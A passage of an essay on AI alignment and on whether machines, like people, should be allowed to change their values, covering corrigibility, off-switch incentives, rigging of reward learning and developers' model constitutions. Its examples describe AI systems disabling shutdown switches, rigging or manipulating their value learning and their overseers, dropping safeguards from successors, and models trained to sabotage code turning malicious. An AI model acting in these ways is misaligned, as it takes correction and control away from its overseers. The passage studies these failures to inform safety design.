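By this test, the plantation owner's change is legitimate, because he could have stopped talking to his neighbour at any time. The churchgoer's is too, if she was free to leave. The radio listener is more like Finley than Elsa. He could have turned the radio off, although he was tired and heard little else. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, which seems right, but it means that the test can't clearly classify the changes caused by much ordinary propaganda.

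A legitimate change can also be a bad one. If the plantation owner's grandson returns to defending slavery through his own free reading, nobody has manipulated him, but he hasn't grown. Ammann's rule would forbid some good changes as illegitimate, such as making everyone in the world peaceful by pressing a button. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse. Upbringing is a harder case because young children direct very little of theirs, and Ammann names parenting and education as areas where her account needs more testing.

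Legitimacy therefore helps to separate growth from manipulation, but not from honest mistakes. Arbital's list of facts, arguments and self-knowledge partly fills that gap. If the radio listener learned the truth about the minority and why the station's owners wanted him to be afraid, he would probably abandon his new view. The plantation owner would hold his new view more firmly if he learned more about slavery. The churchgoer's case depends on whether her beliefs about God are true and how much of her faith comes from grief, so people will keep disagreeing about it.

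A legitimate change in someone's values can reasonably be called growth if it survives further learning, including learning about what caused the change. But "further" suggests that learning moves people in a particular direction. If two people could learn everything relevant and still end up with opposite values, the survival of their values would not show which of them had grown.

### Growth as discovery

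The direction of moral growth would be easy to explain if growth were a kind of discovery. Yudkowsky defends a view of this sort in his 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right*. Like the story of Archimedes and his telephone, the essay starts from the puzzle of how people came to reject slavery. People argue about means by pointing to ends, but they also argue about the things they want for their own sake, and sometimes change their minds.

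Yudkowsky argues that "right" refers to an enormous computation that people carry out but cannot describe. He compares them to someone whose mind automatically sees any group of objects in terms of its remainder after division by five. To this person, 17 objects would seem to share a quality with 2 objects. The person might not know how to count, and might think the quality was attached to the objects. But 17 would still leave a remainder of 2, and anyone who saw a different remainder would be wrong.

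As an account of moral growth, the view has five premises:

1. When a person calls something right, she refers to a fixed standard, which she uses constantly but cannot write down.
2. The standard covers life, happiness, freedom, justice and much else. It also specifies which moral arguments would sway her if she heard them.
3. Her present values are an approximation to the ones she would have after hearing all those arguments.
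4. Moral growth is a change that improves the approximation.
5. The standard itself does not change as she grows.

If all five are true, the ideal for people and the ideal for machines are the same. A growing person keeps her standard and corrects her estimate of what it requires. A machine with a stable goal can do this too, especially if it is a value learner, which treats the right values as unknown and updates its estimate of them.

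Yudkowsky defends the fifth premise with the example of a pill like the one Gandhi refused. If somebody slipped Yudkowsky such a pill, he might kill people, but killing would still be wrong. He uses "right" to mean the standard he holds now, not whatever he wants later. The plantation owner's change counts as a correction for the same reason. If the owner was always someone whom those arguments would move, slavery was already wrong by his own standard when he was buying people.

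A slaveholder might reject every moral argument against slavery. Yudkowsky expects people to agree a great deal, because human minds are built alike, but he doesn't think moral arguments could persuade every possible mind. They would not persuade a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, which never shared the human moral standard.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Propaganda also sways people, so the standard must distinguish arguments from mere pressure. Yudkowsky says it does, because what counts as an argument is part of the standard. This is plausible for crude cases, such as Elsa's cult, but it is much less clear that people already have a complete rule for every book, friend and advertisement that might influence them. Yudkowsky also says that present values approximate an ideal only to the extent that the extrapolation is coherent.

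### Wanting to value something new

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson to ask how anyone can give themselves a new value. If the new value follows from values the person already has, they are only working out what they were committed to, so they haven't really changed. If it doesn't follow, it came to them by accident or through outside influence, so they didn't change themselves.

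Suppose a woman values E and learns that M is the only means to it. If she starts to value M, she has found a new means to an end she already had. Now suppose she used to hate M. Learning that E requires M does not explain why she embraced M instead of giving up E. If she cared about E more than she hated M, her choice again follows from what she already valued. Otherwise, it looks arbitrary.

On the discovery reading, moral growth is change in which new values follow from old ones. Callard thinks this fits some people. She discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. He had to resist his parents and social circle, but had very little to learn about what he wanted.

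A woman who doesn't enjoy classical music but wants to love it may take a class, go to concerts that bore her and find friends who already love it. Callard calls this aspiration, and calls the woman's reasons proleptic because she has only a faint idea now of what is good about the music and expects to understand it properly only once she loves it. She looks up to the listener she is trying to become, and that later self's values, rather than the tastes she started with, determine whether she is succeeding.

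Callard says that the woman's present desires cause her to buy the tickets and her later self provides only the standard for judging the effort, so the future does not have to cause the past. Philosophers often compare people who revise their values to sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. Callard accepts the comparison but notes that the sailors could change the design as they rebuild, turning a rowing boat into a warship or even an aeroplane, plank by plank.

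A defender of the discovery reading could reply that the woman's standard always included whatever would move her after enough concerts. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, considers a similar claim, that people hold their later values in a latent form from the start. She describes a child who hates violence. The child might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If the child's experiences could have led to either view, the child did not hold either one in latent form from the start.

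Ammann also distrusts explanations that appeal to a deeper, unchanging value because, like Bostrom's explanation of new parents, they fit any outcome. When Garry comes to love poetry, one can say he has only found a new source of pleasure, but one could have said the same if he had come to love jazz.

She also argues, less convincingly, that people have limited minds and meet situations they never imagined, so they cannot have had values about all of them in advance. Artificial wombs, for example, may raise questions about parenthood that nobody has yet had reason to consider. But a fixed rule can apply to cases nobody has considered, just as the rules of addition already determine sums no one has worked out. The child who hates violence is a better example, because the starting point and the eventual question are the same and the answer still depends on what happens in between.

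Callard's account explains how a change can be a person's own work even though their earlier values did not imply it. But it is not a complete test of growth either, because a boy can look up to a gangster and work hard at becoming ruthless.

### Which ideal self?

Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for the whole idea of idealised values. He imagines a machine whose goal is written in a particular slot in its program, so that engineers could make the machine far more knowledgeable and check that the goal had not changed. He assumes that people have no such slot. Their beliefs, wishes and habits of thought are tangled together, so a procedure for improving someone's thinking also partly determines what that person ends up wanting.

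Someone therefore has to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing. Knowing all the facts would not tell a person how to weigh loyalty against fairness, even though complete information seems like a neutral standard. If she uses the methods of reflection she favours now, they may conflict, or she may be wrong about them. Using the methods she would favour after ideal reflection is circular, because she would first have to know what ideal reflection is.

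The order in which people learn things could also matter. Suppose we measure how much a woman cares about strangers on a scale from 0 to 1, and she starts at 0.5. A memoir raises any reader above 0.3 to 0.9, and a novel lowers any reader below 0.7 to 0.1. Neither book affects readers outside its range. If she reads the memoir first, she moves to 0.9 and the novel then has no effect. If she reads the novel first, she moves to 0.1 and the memoir has no effect. Either way she has read both books, and rereading them won't change how much she cares.

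Both of her possible later selves are fully informed about the books, and each endorses how she got there. If real moral development is like this, the third premise of the discovery reading fails, because there is no single set of values that her present values approximate.

Carlsmith thinks that a person's possible ideal selves might still agree on a good deal. Probably none of them would want to spend their resources on torturing cats, so doing that would be a mistake by all of their standards. Where they disagree, he sees them as advisers. The person has to choose between them, and her choice partly creates her values.

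Carlsmith goes further and says that a person could reject her ideal self even if every procedure led to the same one. A man who learned that he would become a villain after perfect reflection could treat this as just another fact about himself. This argument is less persuasive if the procedures really include everything he would want from reflection, since his wish not to be a villain would already have shaped the result. But his response is reasonable if he doubts the procedures, and nobody has yet described one in enough detail to remove such doubts.

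Yudkowsky has since described human change in a way that fits the discovery reading poorly. With Nate Soares, he wrote *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* for the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, they consider people who at first see no reason to care about the enslavement of another tribe but later come to think it matters. To Yudkowsky and Soares, this seems to be a change in whom those people ultimately care about, not just in their predictions or strategy.

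Yudkowsky and Soares also give a gentler example. Someone drives to the grocery store a hundred times because she needs groceries. Then she moves to another city and feels sad that she will never make that drive again. She has come to value the drive a little for its own sake, though it was once only a means. Yudkowsky and Soares also know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a particular thought on a particular day when they were about six. These people doubt that the same thought would inevitably have come to them on another day, or would have mattered as much.

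Memories of this kind are weak evidence, since nobody can repeat their childhood to test them. But Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people seem to do something "more contingent and path-dependent and messy" than noticing conflicts among their values and resolving them. They mention that decision theory could be extended to let an agent be uncertain about its own utilities or have preferences about how those utilities should change, but they think the human process is more complicated than that.

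The 2008 essay and the supplement could both be right, since a person's terminal values could change while some deeper standard for changing them stayed fixed. But that standard would have to lead to the same result whether or not a six-year-old happened to have a particular thought one day, and the supplement gives little reason to expect that.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people use their present values to decide how to change, trying to weaken what they find ugly in themselves and strengthen what they find beautiful. Over many steps, their values can still end up far from where they started. An abolitionist in 1800 might have approved of his children's moral opinions, and they of their own children's, and so on through eight generations, yet he could still have been appalled by the opinions of 2000. Designers of a self-modifying machine want to prevent this kind of accumulated change.

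### What the field values in growth

None of these writers values change for its own sake. Yudkowsky excludes changes that people would reject if they knew more, and Ammann excludes changes that people could not direct. Ord and MacAskill want people to think before they do anything irreversible. Some people who hope for moral growth also fear that humanity's descendants will drift into values that nobody today would want.

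But their conditions mostly concern the process, and they do not insist that people's present selves approve of where it ends. Even in 2004, Yudkowsky thought there was probably no single grand theory of ethics for people to discover. He expected that they would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". If humanity's future depended on choices that people had not yet made, he wanted the machine to leave their options open. He would also accept any of several self-consistent outcomes, as long as people ended up in a good place to live.

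The field mostly values change that people would endorse on reflection, and it leaves open what they will endorse. People can grow by discovering an answer that every reasonable way of reflecting leads to, as may be the case for slavery, and a machine with a stable goal can discover it too. But when reflection could lead to different answers, people who hope for growth accept that they may acquire terminal values that their earlier values did not imply. A machine that protects a fixed utility function would avoid that risk.

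## Which part of a machine is meant to stay fixed

A self-modifying machine needs something that stays fixed, or nothing will guide its changes. But the fixed part does not have to be a finished set of values. Suppose Archimedes could have built any of three machines:

- **A machine that keeps particular values.** If its builders thought slavery right in itself, it will defend slavery for as long as it runs, however much else it learns.
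- **A machine that keeps a procedure for finding out what is right.** It may start by accepting slavery and later reject it, if the procedure leads there.
- **A machine that keeps its acceptance of correction.** It will uphold slavery until the people in charge tell it to stop, and it will start again if they change their minds.

Fixing particular values is the simplest choice, but any list is likely to leave something out. In 2004, Yudkowsky compared human wants to a sum with hundreds of terms. If programmers copied only ten of them, even perfectly, the machine would give no weight to the rest. It might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty, and a stable machine would keep doing so.

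### A machine that corrects its programmers

Yudkowsky (2001) had already tried to keep a procedure fixed instead, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent machine. His ideal machine would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If somebody later wrote a better book with a different philosophy, the machine would redesign itself to match.

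An ordinary goal-seeker would refuse a change to its goals, for the same reason that Gandhi refused the pill. Yudkowsky proposed making the machine treat its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which he called Friendliness. The machine would then drop a mistaken goal, just as people drop a method once they learn that it doesn't work.

In his example, the machine estimates that an action has a 90 percent chance of being friendly. It also estimates that its programmer would condemn a friendly action once in 10,000 times and an unfriendly one nine times in ten. Out of 100,000 cases, she would condemn 9 friendly actions and 9,000 unfriendly ones. So if she condemns this action, the chance that it is unfriendly rises from 10 percent to 99.9 percent. The machine also has a reason to keep listening to her, because cutting her off would make it less likely to find its remaining mistakes.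 According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a machine needs this kind of uncertainty as soon as it can resist changes to its goals.

Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. If the programmer's approval defines a goal, the machine will pursue the approval. In one of his scenarios, a machine concludes that its real aim is its programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire the programmer's brain to make him completely satisfied.

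The machine also can't rely only on its programmers' verdicts, which may all be wrong. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to learn where the verdicts come from. A **shaper** is anything that produces a person's moral opinions or changes other shapers. Examples are the belief that everyone counts equally and the deeper habit of expecting a reason when somebody gets special treatment. If someone proposed that a machine give half weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P, most people would reject the idea at once because they could see no reason for it.

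A machine that learned shapers could correct the people who taught it. Suppose Archimedes defends slavery by saying that people who cannot govern themselves need masters, and he believes that enslaved people cannot govern themselves. The machine could keep his principle, correct his false belief, and conclude that enslaved people do not need masters. It would have more trouble with a slaveholder who knew all the facts and did not care. The machine could then appeal only to a deeper shaper, such as the demand for a reason, and the slaveholder might not have one that is strong enough.

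An **anchor** is an opinion whose causes the machine does not fully know. For example, a programmer might say that the machine should never read private letters, and give an argument, but add that she may have other reasons she can't put into words. If the argument turns out to be bad, the machine keeps the rule, since there may be another good reason for it, and looks for that reason by questioning her or studying how people think. Yudkowsky advised programmers not to make everything an anchor out of nervousness, because the machine would work out that nervousness was the cause.

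The design itself might be mistaken, including the idea of shapers. Yudkowsky calls one way of correcting such mistakes **causal validity semantics**. The machine treats its goals and code as the result of a chain of causes, and identifies which of those causes were part of what its makers were trying to do. If someone trying to type "friendly" produces "frqendly", the "q" was not part of the plan, so the typist corrects it. The machine would treat a bug, a stray burst of radiation or a misguided design principle in the same way, and rebuild itself as its makers should have built it.

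This raises the question of what makes the makers' purposes valid. Yudkowsky thought people naturally assume that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, but the chain of causes goes back to a time before life, when there were no valid purposes. He admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part". His provisional answer was to evaluate each shaper against the whole network of shapers, so that no principle could be kept merely because it met its own standard.

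Yudkowsky hoped that the method would lead any competent team to the same machine, because human minds have much in common. But if the order in which someone reads two books can determine how much she comes to care about strangers, two teams could apply the method faithfully and build machines with different values. His later description of human change as contingent and path-dependent suggests that this is more likely than he thought in 2001.

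### A procedure that may replace itself

The 2004 plan fixed even less. Yudkowsky called the machine's first procedure for working out extrapolated volition the **initial dynamic**. It would only have to work well enough to determine what procedure people would want in its place, so programmers would not have to get it exactly right. The answer might be a better procedure, a constitution or no AI at all, and the machine would then rewrite itself, replace itself or shut down.

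The plan resembles a constitution that citizens can amend, including the clause on amendments. Any part of the original text may disappear. The link between each version and the next is supposed to last, since each version is replaced only by something it concludes people would want.

This link was meant to give Yudkowsky the utility function he wanted, one that would stay correctable through every rewrite. He complained that other plans for AI morality offered no way to recover if the programmers chose the wrong principles. In his plan, correction was part of the machine's ordinary work: "If we scream, the rules change". If the machine predicted that people would scream later, it would change the rules in advance.

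Some rules are much easier to put in than to take out. Yudkowsky first wanted the machine to strike a kind of political compromise between people's wishes, but he changed his mind within two days, because people who have to compromise about whether to abolish compromise will hardly ever abolish it. He therefore wanted the initial dynamic to contain as few steps that are hard to reverse as possible. He also wanted a young machine to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess, when people's wishes were too chaotic to predict.

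The plan's weakness is that the first version determines what should replace it. If that version gives too much weight to people who state their wishes forcefully, it will do so again when it estimates what procedure humanity would want next, and those people may prefer a procedure that favours them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable starting points might lead to different self-consistent results. The programmers' choices could therefore still matter after the machine had replaced all their code.

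### When a learner chooses its teacher

Both of Yudkowsky's designs are forms of value learning. A machine that acts while it learns can influence the evidence about which values are right. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts whatever answer the parent gives. The child can earn 10 units of reward if it learns to value being a banker, but only 1 if it learns to value being a doctor, because banking is the easier goal.

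Suppose the child thinks that each career is equally likely to be the right one. One parent knows the answer and will give it honestly. The other always says "banker". The child's choice depends on how it scores the results:

| Parent the child asks | Score by the values the child will adopt | Score if the right career is a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Honest parent | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Parent who always says "banker" | 10 | 5 |

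If the child scores the future by the values it will have then, it asks the parent who always says "banker" and is certain of 10. The hedonistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues reasons this way when it rewrites its goals so that they are easy to satisfy. In the last column, banking is worth nothing to a child who should have been a doctor. The second parent's answer contains no information, so a child who follows it has only an even chance of earning 10 and would do better to ask the honest parent.

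Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process **riggable** if the agent can push it, on average, towards some values and away from others. Let π be the agent's plan of action, *h* a possible history of what it does and observes, and R*ₕ* the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after that history, weighted by their probabilities. The process is **unriggable** if

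Σ P(*h* | π) × R*ₕ* is the same for every plan π

where the sum runs over all complete histories, and the condition must hold from every point at which the agent could choose a new plan. The child's process fails. Asking the honest parent gives an average of half "banker" and half "doctor", and asking the other parent gives "banker" alone.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gains by losing. The reward is still equally likely to favor a win for white or for black, so the averages do not change. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the reward.

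A stronger condition deals with this. A process is **uninfluenceable** if the right values depend only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change, so the agent learns them by finding out which world it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the designs in a small simulated grid, where an agent could walk to some money, to a stethoscope or to either parent. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1 units. In one test, the agent had the information that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Its values would stay half "banker" and half "doctor" as long as it did not ask, so it avoided both parents and took the money. It earned 4.9 units by its own values but lost 0.1 by the correct ones. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

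Designers can make the process that sets a machine's goal uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual, a fact about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose they tell a machine to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now. The machine can then write the goal itself. It can't change its goal this way if they instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had they never switched it on.

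Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to rule out rigging must therefore settle a great deal in advance, which leaves little room for moral growth. If Archimedes had told his machine to follow whatever the people of Syracuse would have written that evening without it, the machine could not have rigged the answer, but later generations could not have improved it either. He could instead have asked what they would have written after centuries of reflection, a form of extrapolated volition, but that would have been much harder to predict. If living people keep teaching the machine, it can learn from their moral growth, but it also has a reason to influence what they teach.

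### Accepting correction

Designers who want people to keep teaching a machine have to protect people's ability to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". A corrigible machine shuts down when told to. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, the machine tends to repair it or at least to tell its programmers.

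The words "regard as" matter because the creators may be mistaken. The machine in Yudkowsky's 2001 design treats a correction as evidence, which can be outweighed. Suppose it sees only a one-in-a-million chance that its plan is unfriendly. If its programmer condemns the plan, and is as reliable as before, that chance rises to slightly less than 1 percent. The machine will conclude that she has almost certainly made one of her rare mistakes, whereas a corrigible machine would stop even if it reached the same conclusion.

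In *Re*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) suggested a reason for a young machine to defer to its programmers even when it can find no error in its own thinking. In an imaginary conversation, a programmer tells an AI called Aileen that if her plans horrify her programmers, the programmers are probably right. If she defers and they are wrong, they can probably fix the mistake later, but if she defies them and they are right, it may be too late.

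Aileen objects that her reasoning would override this advice in exactly the cases it was meant for. The programmer replies that if she can see the programmers' mistake now, she will probably still be able to see it after giving way. She accepts this, but infers that programmers who contradict their earlier advice to win her agreement are more likely to be wrong. The programmer agrees, and adds that the rule will lapse when she has grown up, though she should keep it a little longer than seems necessary.

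This deference lasts only while the machine accepts the argument for it and considers itself immature. That is an advantage if the machine becomes wiser than its programmers, but dangerous if it wrongly concludes that it has. Soares and colleagues want a more durable safeguard: a corrigible machine must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even when it builds other systems or modifies itself. Otherwise that ability could disappear in a single generation, like the email check that the sales AI left out of its successor.

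Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an attempt to design a switch that a machine would keep even when it can modify itself. Pressing the switch changes the machine's utility function to another, such as one for shutting down safely. The machine is meant to have an incentive to preserve the switch, but no incentive to prevent people from pressing it or to make them press it.

Suppose a machine expects 10 units of utility from continuing to work and none from shutting down. It then has a reason to disable its off switch. If its designers give it a compensating 10 units whenever someone presses the switch, it will be indifferent to being shut down. If they give it 12 units, it would try to get someone to press the switch.

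Making a machine indifferent to whether its switch is pressed does not make it value the switch. If the effort of copying the switch into a successor lowers the machine's expected utility from 10 units to 9.9, the machine leaves the switch out. Designers therefore need to give the machine another reason to keep the switch, and the successor must inherit that reason.

One attraction of corrigibility is that designers don't first have to settle what is good. Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all of human value. But a machine that is neutral between values will also serve bad ones. A corrigible machine in Syracuse would have helped to end slavery once its overseers opposed the practice, and to restore it if they changed their minds. Any moral growth would have had to happen in the overseers, who might have been slaveholders.

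The overseers must also remain free to grow. A machine could follow every instruction and still influence which instructions it is given. The personal assistants modelled by Tomašev and colleagues do this when they pull users back towards the values those users used to hold. The assistants have no plan to manipulate anyone, so forbidding deliberate manipulation would not be enough.

### A limit on the pace of change

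Ben Goertzel, a longtime general AI researcher, doubts that designers can keep any part of an advanced machine permanently fixed. The parts that can change will often work around the part that can't, and the machine may persuade or bribe somebody to alter the fixed part. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he proposes giving the machine **metagoals**, which are goals about how its other goals should change.

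A metagoal for stability makes each change smaller than the one before. Let G(*t*) be the machine's goals at time *t*, let *N* be the length of a period, and let *d* measure the distance between two sets of goals. The machine tries to ensure that

*d*(G(*t* + *N*), G(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(G(*t*), G(*t* − *N*))

for some fixed *c* below 1. If *c* is ½ and the goals move by 1 unit in the first period, they move by less than ½ in the next, less than ¼ in the one after, and less than 2 units altogether. Goertzel expects outside events to keep disturbing a real machine, so that its goals tremble slightly instead of coming to rest.

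A metagoal for what Goertzel calls moderated goal evolution lets the goals keep moving but limits their speed:

*d*(G(*t* + *N*), G(*t*)) ≤ *k*

Limiting how far a machine's goals can move in each period gives people time to notice a change and respond. It does not limit the total change, since goals that can move 1 unit per period can move 100 units in 100 periods. It also does not distinguish growth from decay, because a machine can become cruel slowly.

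Goertzel also considers machines that may revise the metagoal and the measure of distance. He argues that a smarter machine will probably find better ways of comparing goals, and he would limit the speed of these revisions too. But a gradual change in the measure could hide a large change in the goals. Suppose the machine compares two sets of goals by counting the situations in which they recommend different actions. If it slowly stops counting situations that involve foreigners, it could abandon all concern for foreigners and record no change.

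He prefers a hybrid design. The machine would allow moderate changes to its goals when it could manage them reliably, and hold its goals steady when it could not. If its goals went badly unfulfilled for a long time, it would favour changing them. If it found no other way to survive or grow, it could attempt "more adventurous self-modification".

People are often wise to give up hopeless ambitions. But a machine allowed to drop a goal because it is hard has the same incentive as the child who would rather be told to become a banker. For example, a machine trying to cure a stubborn disease might gradually shift its goal to curing an easier one. Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and he expects metagoals to make good behaviour more likely but not to guarantee it.

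### What developers now ask for

Developers of current AI models write documents describing how they want the models to behave, and these documents differ in how much they rely on particular values, on judgement and on acceptance of correction.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 for its model Claude, distinguishes between giving a model clear rules to follow and cultivating good values and judgement in it. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document's primary audience is Claude itself, and that Anthropic explains to it the reasons behind the values.

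According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic keeps rigid rules only for "hard constraints", which are absolute bans on certain critical behaviours. It worries that narrower rules, such as always recommending professional help when someone discusses their feelings, might teach a model to care more about following the rule than about helping. The bans are the part of the document most like a fixed list of values. The rest relies on Claude to apply broad principles to new cases, so its understanding of those principles can develop.

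Anthropic ranks human oversight above ethics in Claude's priorities, though only for now. It asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI "during the current phase of development". It also calls the constitution "no doubt flawed in many ways", which is a good reason for the ranking, since a model that had absorbed a flawed value might otherwise resist having it corrected. Like the advice to Aileen, the ranking has a time limit, so it matters who decides when the phase is over. If the model decided, its acceptance of oversight would depend on its opinion of its own maturity.

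OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it since. The first version set out a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of developers who build products on a model, which in turn outrank those of users. This order fixes whose instructions take priority but leaves the people at the top free to change what they ask for. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained models on the text of its safety rules and taught them to reason about the rules before answering. A model trained this way can get better at applying the rules, but the rules still come from OpenAI.

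Microsoft's stated aim is closest to corrigibility. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that the company wants advanced AI that serves people and works within limits, not an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. That seems to imply that a model should accept being shut down and should let a job fail rather than exceed its limits.

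Anthropic and OpenAI treat their own texts as open to revision, and all three companies want people to stay in control as models become more capable. A model may come to understand its values better, but the companies decide when to change the values they train into the next model. If the companies have made a moral mistake that their whole society shares, a model that accepts their oversight can point it out, but the companies have to correct it.

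## Reasons to treat machines differently from people

An Anthropic employee who comes to think eating meat is wrong can live by that view without anyone's permission, whereas Claude has to leave any such change in its own values to Anthropic. Four arguments might justify this difference, based on where a machine's values start, whom it acts for, how much power it has, and whether people can tell its moral insights from its faults. Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it may justify keeping a machine's values steady only until people have a good way to check them.

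### Where reflection starts

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a machine that reflects on its values to grow as people do. Their argument in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind that revises its values uses its present values to choose the revisions.
2. People start from human values, so their revisions take them in a human direction.
3. A machine will probably start from values that differ from human ones.
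4. So a machine that revises its values will go in a direction of its own, and people will have little reason to call the result growth.

Human evolution supports the first premise. People who understand evolution still use contraceptives, as Tegmark pointed out, and few want to spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. Most would rather love a few children. Natural selection did not make people care about their genes above everything else, or even want to. A machine could likewise understand exactly what its makers intended it to be without wanting to become that.

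Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Like the machine that wants paper clips, it would correct its false beliefs but not its goal. If it examined the goal, it would find that having it leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. An observer might wonder why such a clever machine doesn't get bored, but the machine could ask in return why people haven't stopped loving their families.

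Reflection could also undo a partial success. Curiosity leads people to explore even when they can't work out what they would gain, and people have come to value it for its own sake. A machine might acquire the same impulse in training without coming to value it. Once it could calculate what a piece of information was worth, it would no longer need curiosity and might remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a machine could remove kindness in the same way.

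The third premise is open to challenge because today's language models learn from human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text. On this account, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to.

Some of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to slip security holes into code when the user had asked for ordinary code. These models began to talk about harming people or taking over the world. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if training teaches a model what sort of character the Assistant is, because someone who sabotages code unasked is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes insecure code on request.

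The Assistant can be so human-like that it makes mistakes. One Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic adds in *persona selection model*, a shorter post on the same work, that it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. If the Assistant starts with something like a human character, its reflection may go in a human direction too.

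Yudkowsky and Soares grant that human writing helps, but not much. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of their online supplement, they compare training on that writing to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typing errors, which improves the monkeys' chances enormously but still leaves the task hopeless. A related page, *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, adds that a machine would not respond to a kindergarten as a child does, because its design is so different from a child's.

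The comparison with monkeys is too pessimistic, because monkeys type at random, while training rewards a model for predicting what people write. The range of acceptable values may also be wider than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in every case that matters. He thinks a machine's values need to produce safe behaviour only in the situations it will face. They would have to be much closer to exactly right if people put the machine in charge of everything, which he opposes.

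However, the evidence for human-like characters is about how training changes a model, so we can infer little from it about what a model would do if it could redesign itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect curiosity to disappear at that stage. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. The underlying network might have its own goals and play the Assistant only to serve them, or it might have no goals and run the character as a computer runs a simulation.

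A human-like character also may not be good. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paper clips. Marks and colleagues think it took this goal from stories about dangerous AI. Even decent people may not agree after reflection. Carlsmith raises this worry in *An even deeper atheism* when he asks how much human hearts differ.

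If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a machine would start with values unlike ours, keeping those values fixed would not correct them. A machine that valued making cheesecake would keep making it. Their argument is a reason not to rely on a machine's own reflection to repair its values. It would support permanent stability only for a machine whose values people already knew to be right. The argument would be much weaker if people could confirm that a machine started with values like human values and revised them in similar ways.

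### Acting for others

Suppose the woman who left money in her will for her grandchildren's university education chose a trustee to manage it. Years later, the trustee becomes convinced that mosquito nets do more good than degrees, and he spends the fund on nets. He may be right, and the nets may save many lives. He has still failed as a trustee, though he would have been free to spend his own savings that way.

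The premises of the argument from this case to machines are that a machine people build to act for them holds its powers as a trustee does, and that a trustee may not change the purpose of a trust on his own authority, even for a better one. It follows that the machine may not, on its own authority, change the purposes it serves. A person living her own life and spending her own money is under no such restriction.

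This still leaves a machine room for moral growth. The trustee can change his mind about what matters most, tell the family so, and try to persuade them. He also has to interpret the will. If a grandchild wants to train as an electrician, the trustee must decide whether a technical college counts as a university, and he may come to understand the grandmother's purpose better. His role forbids only acting on a new purpose without permission.

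Dale and Saad (2024) suggest in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that whose permission a machine needs depends on what it can affect. A personal assistant that can significantly affect only its user may properly follow that user's preferences. An AI that acts for a company or a democratic body should probably follow the combined preferences of the people with a stake in it. An AI that could shape the whole future of humanity should not depend on any one person's whims, but nobody has yet settled who the beneficiaries would be in that case or how they could agree to change the trust.

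The comparison with a trustee fits a tool better than a being with interests of its own. Human trustees agree to serve, can resign, and have lives outside the role. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes three core conditions for regarding an AI system as a person. One is agency, which involves mental states such as beliefs, intentions and goals. The paper notes that people already describe some AI systems in these terms, rightly or wrongly, and that they also describe animals that are not persons this way.

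Dale and Saad mention, but do not pursue, the idea that AI systems whose interests count morally might have a right to some say in their own values. They add that people might have reason to give AI systems some control over their values even if the systems had no moral standing, because this could encourage them to cooperate. Marks and colleagues also raise a practical concern. If a model represents the Assistant as having a human-like character, it may also represent the Assistant as resenting work it never agreed to do, whether or not the Assistant is conscious. They therefore recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral standing, and perhaps not using it in ways that no plausible character would accept.

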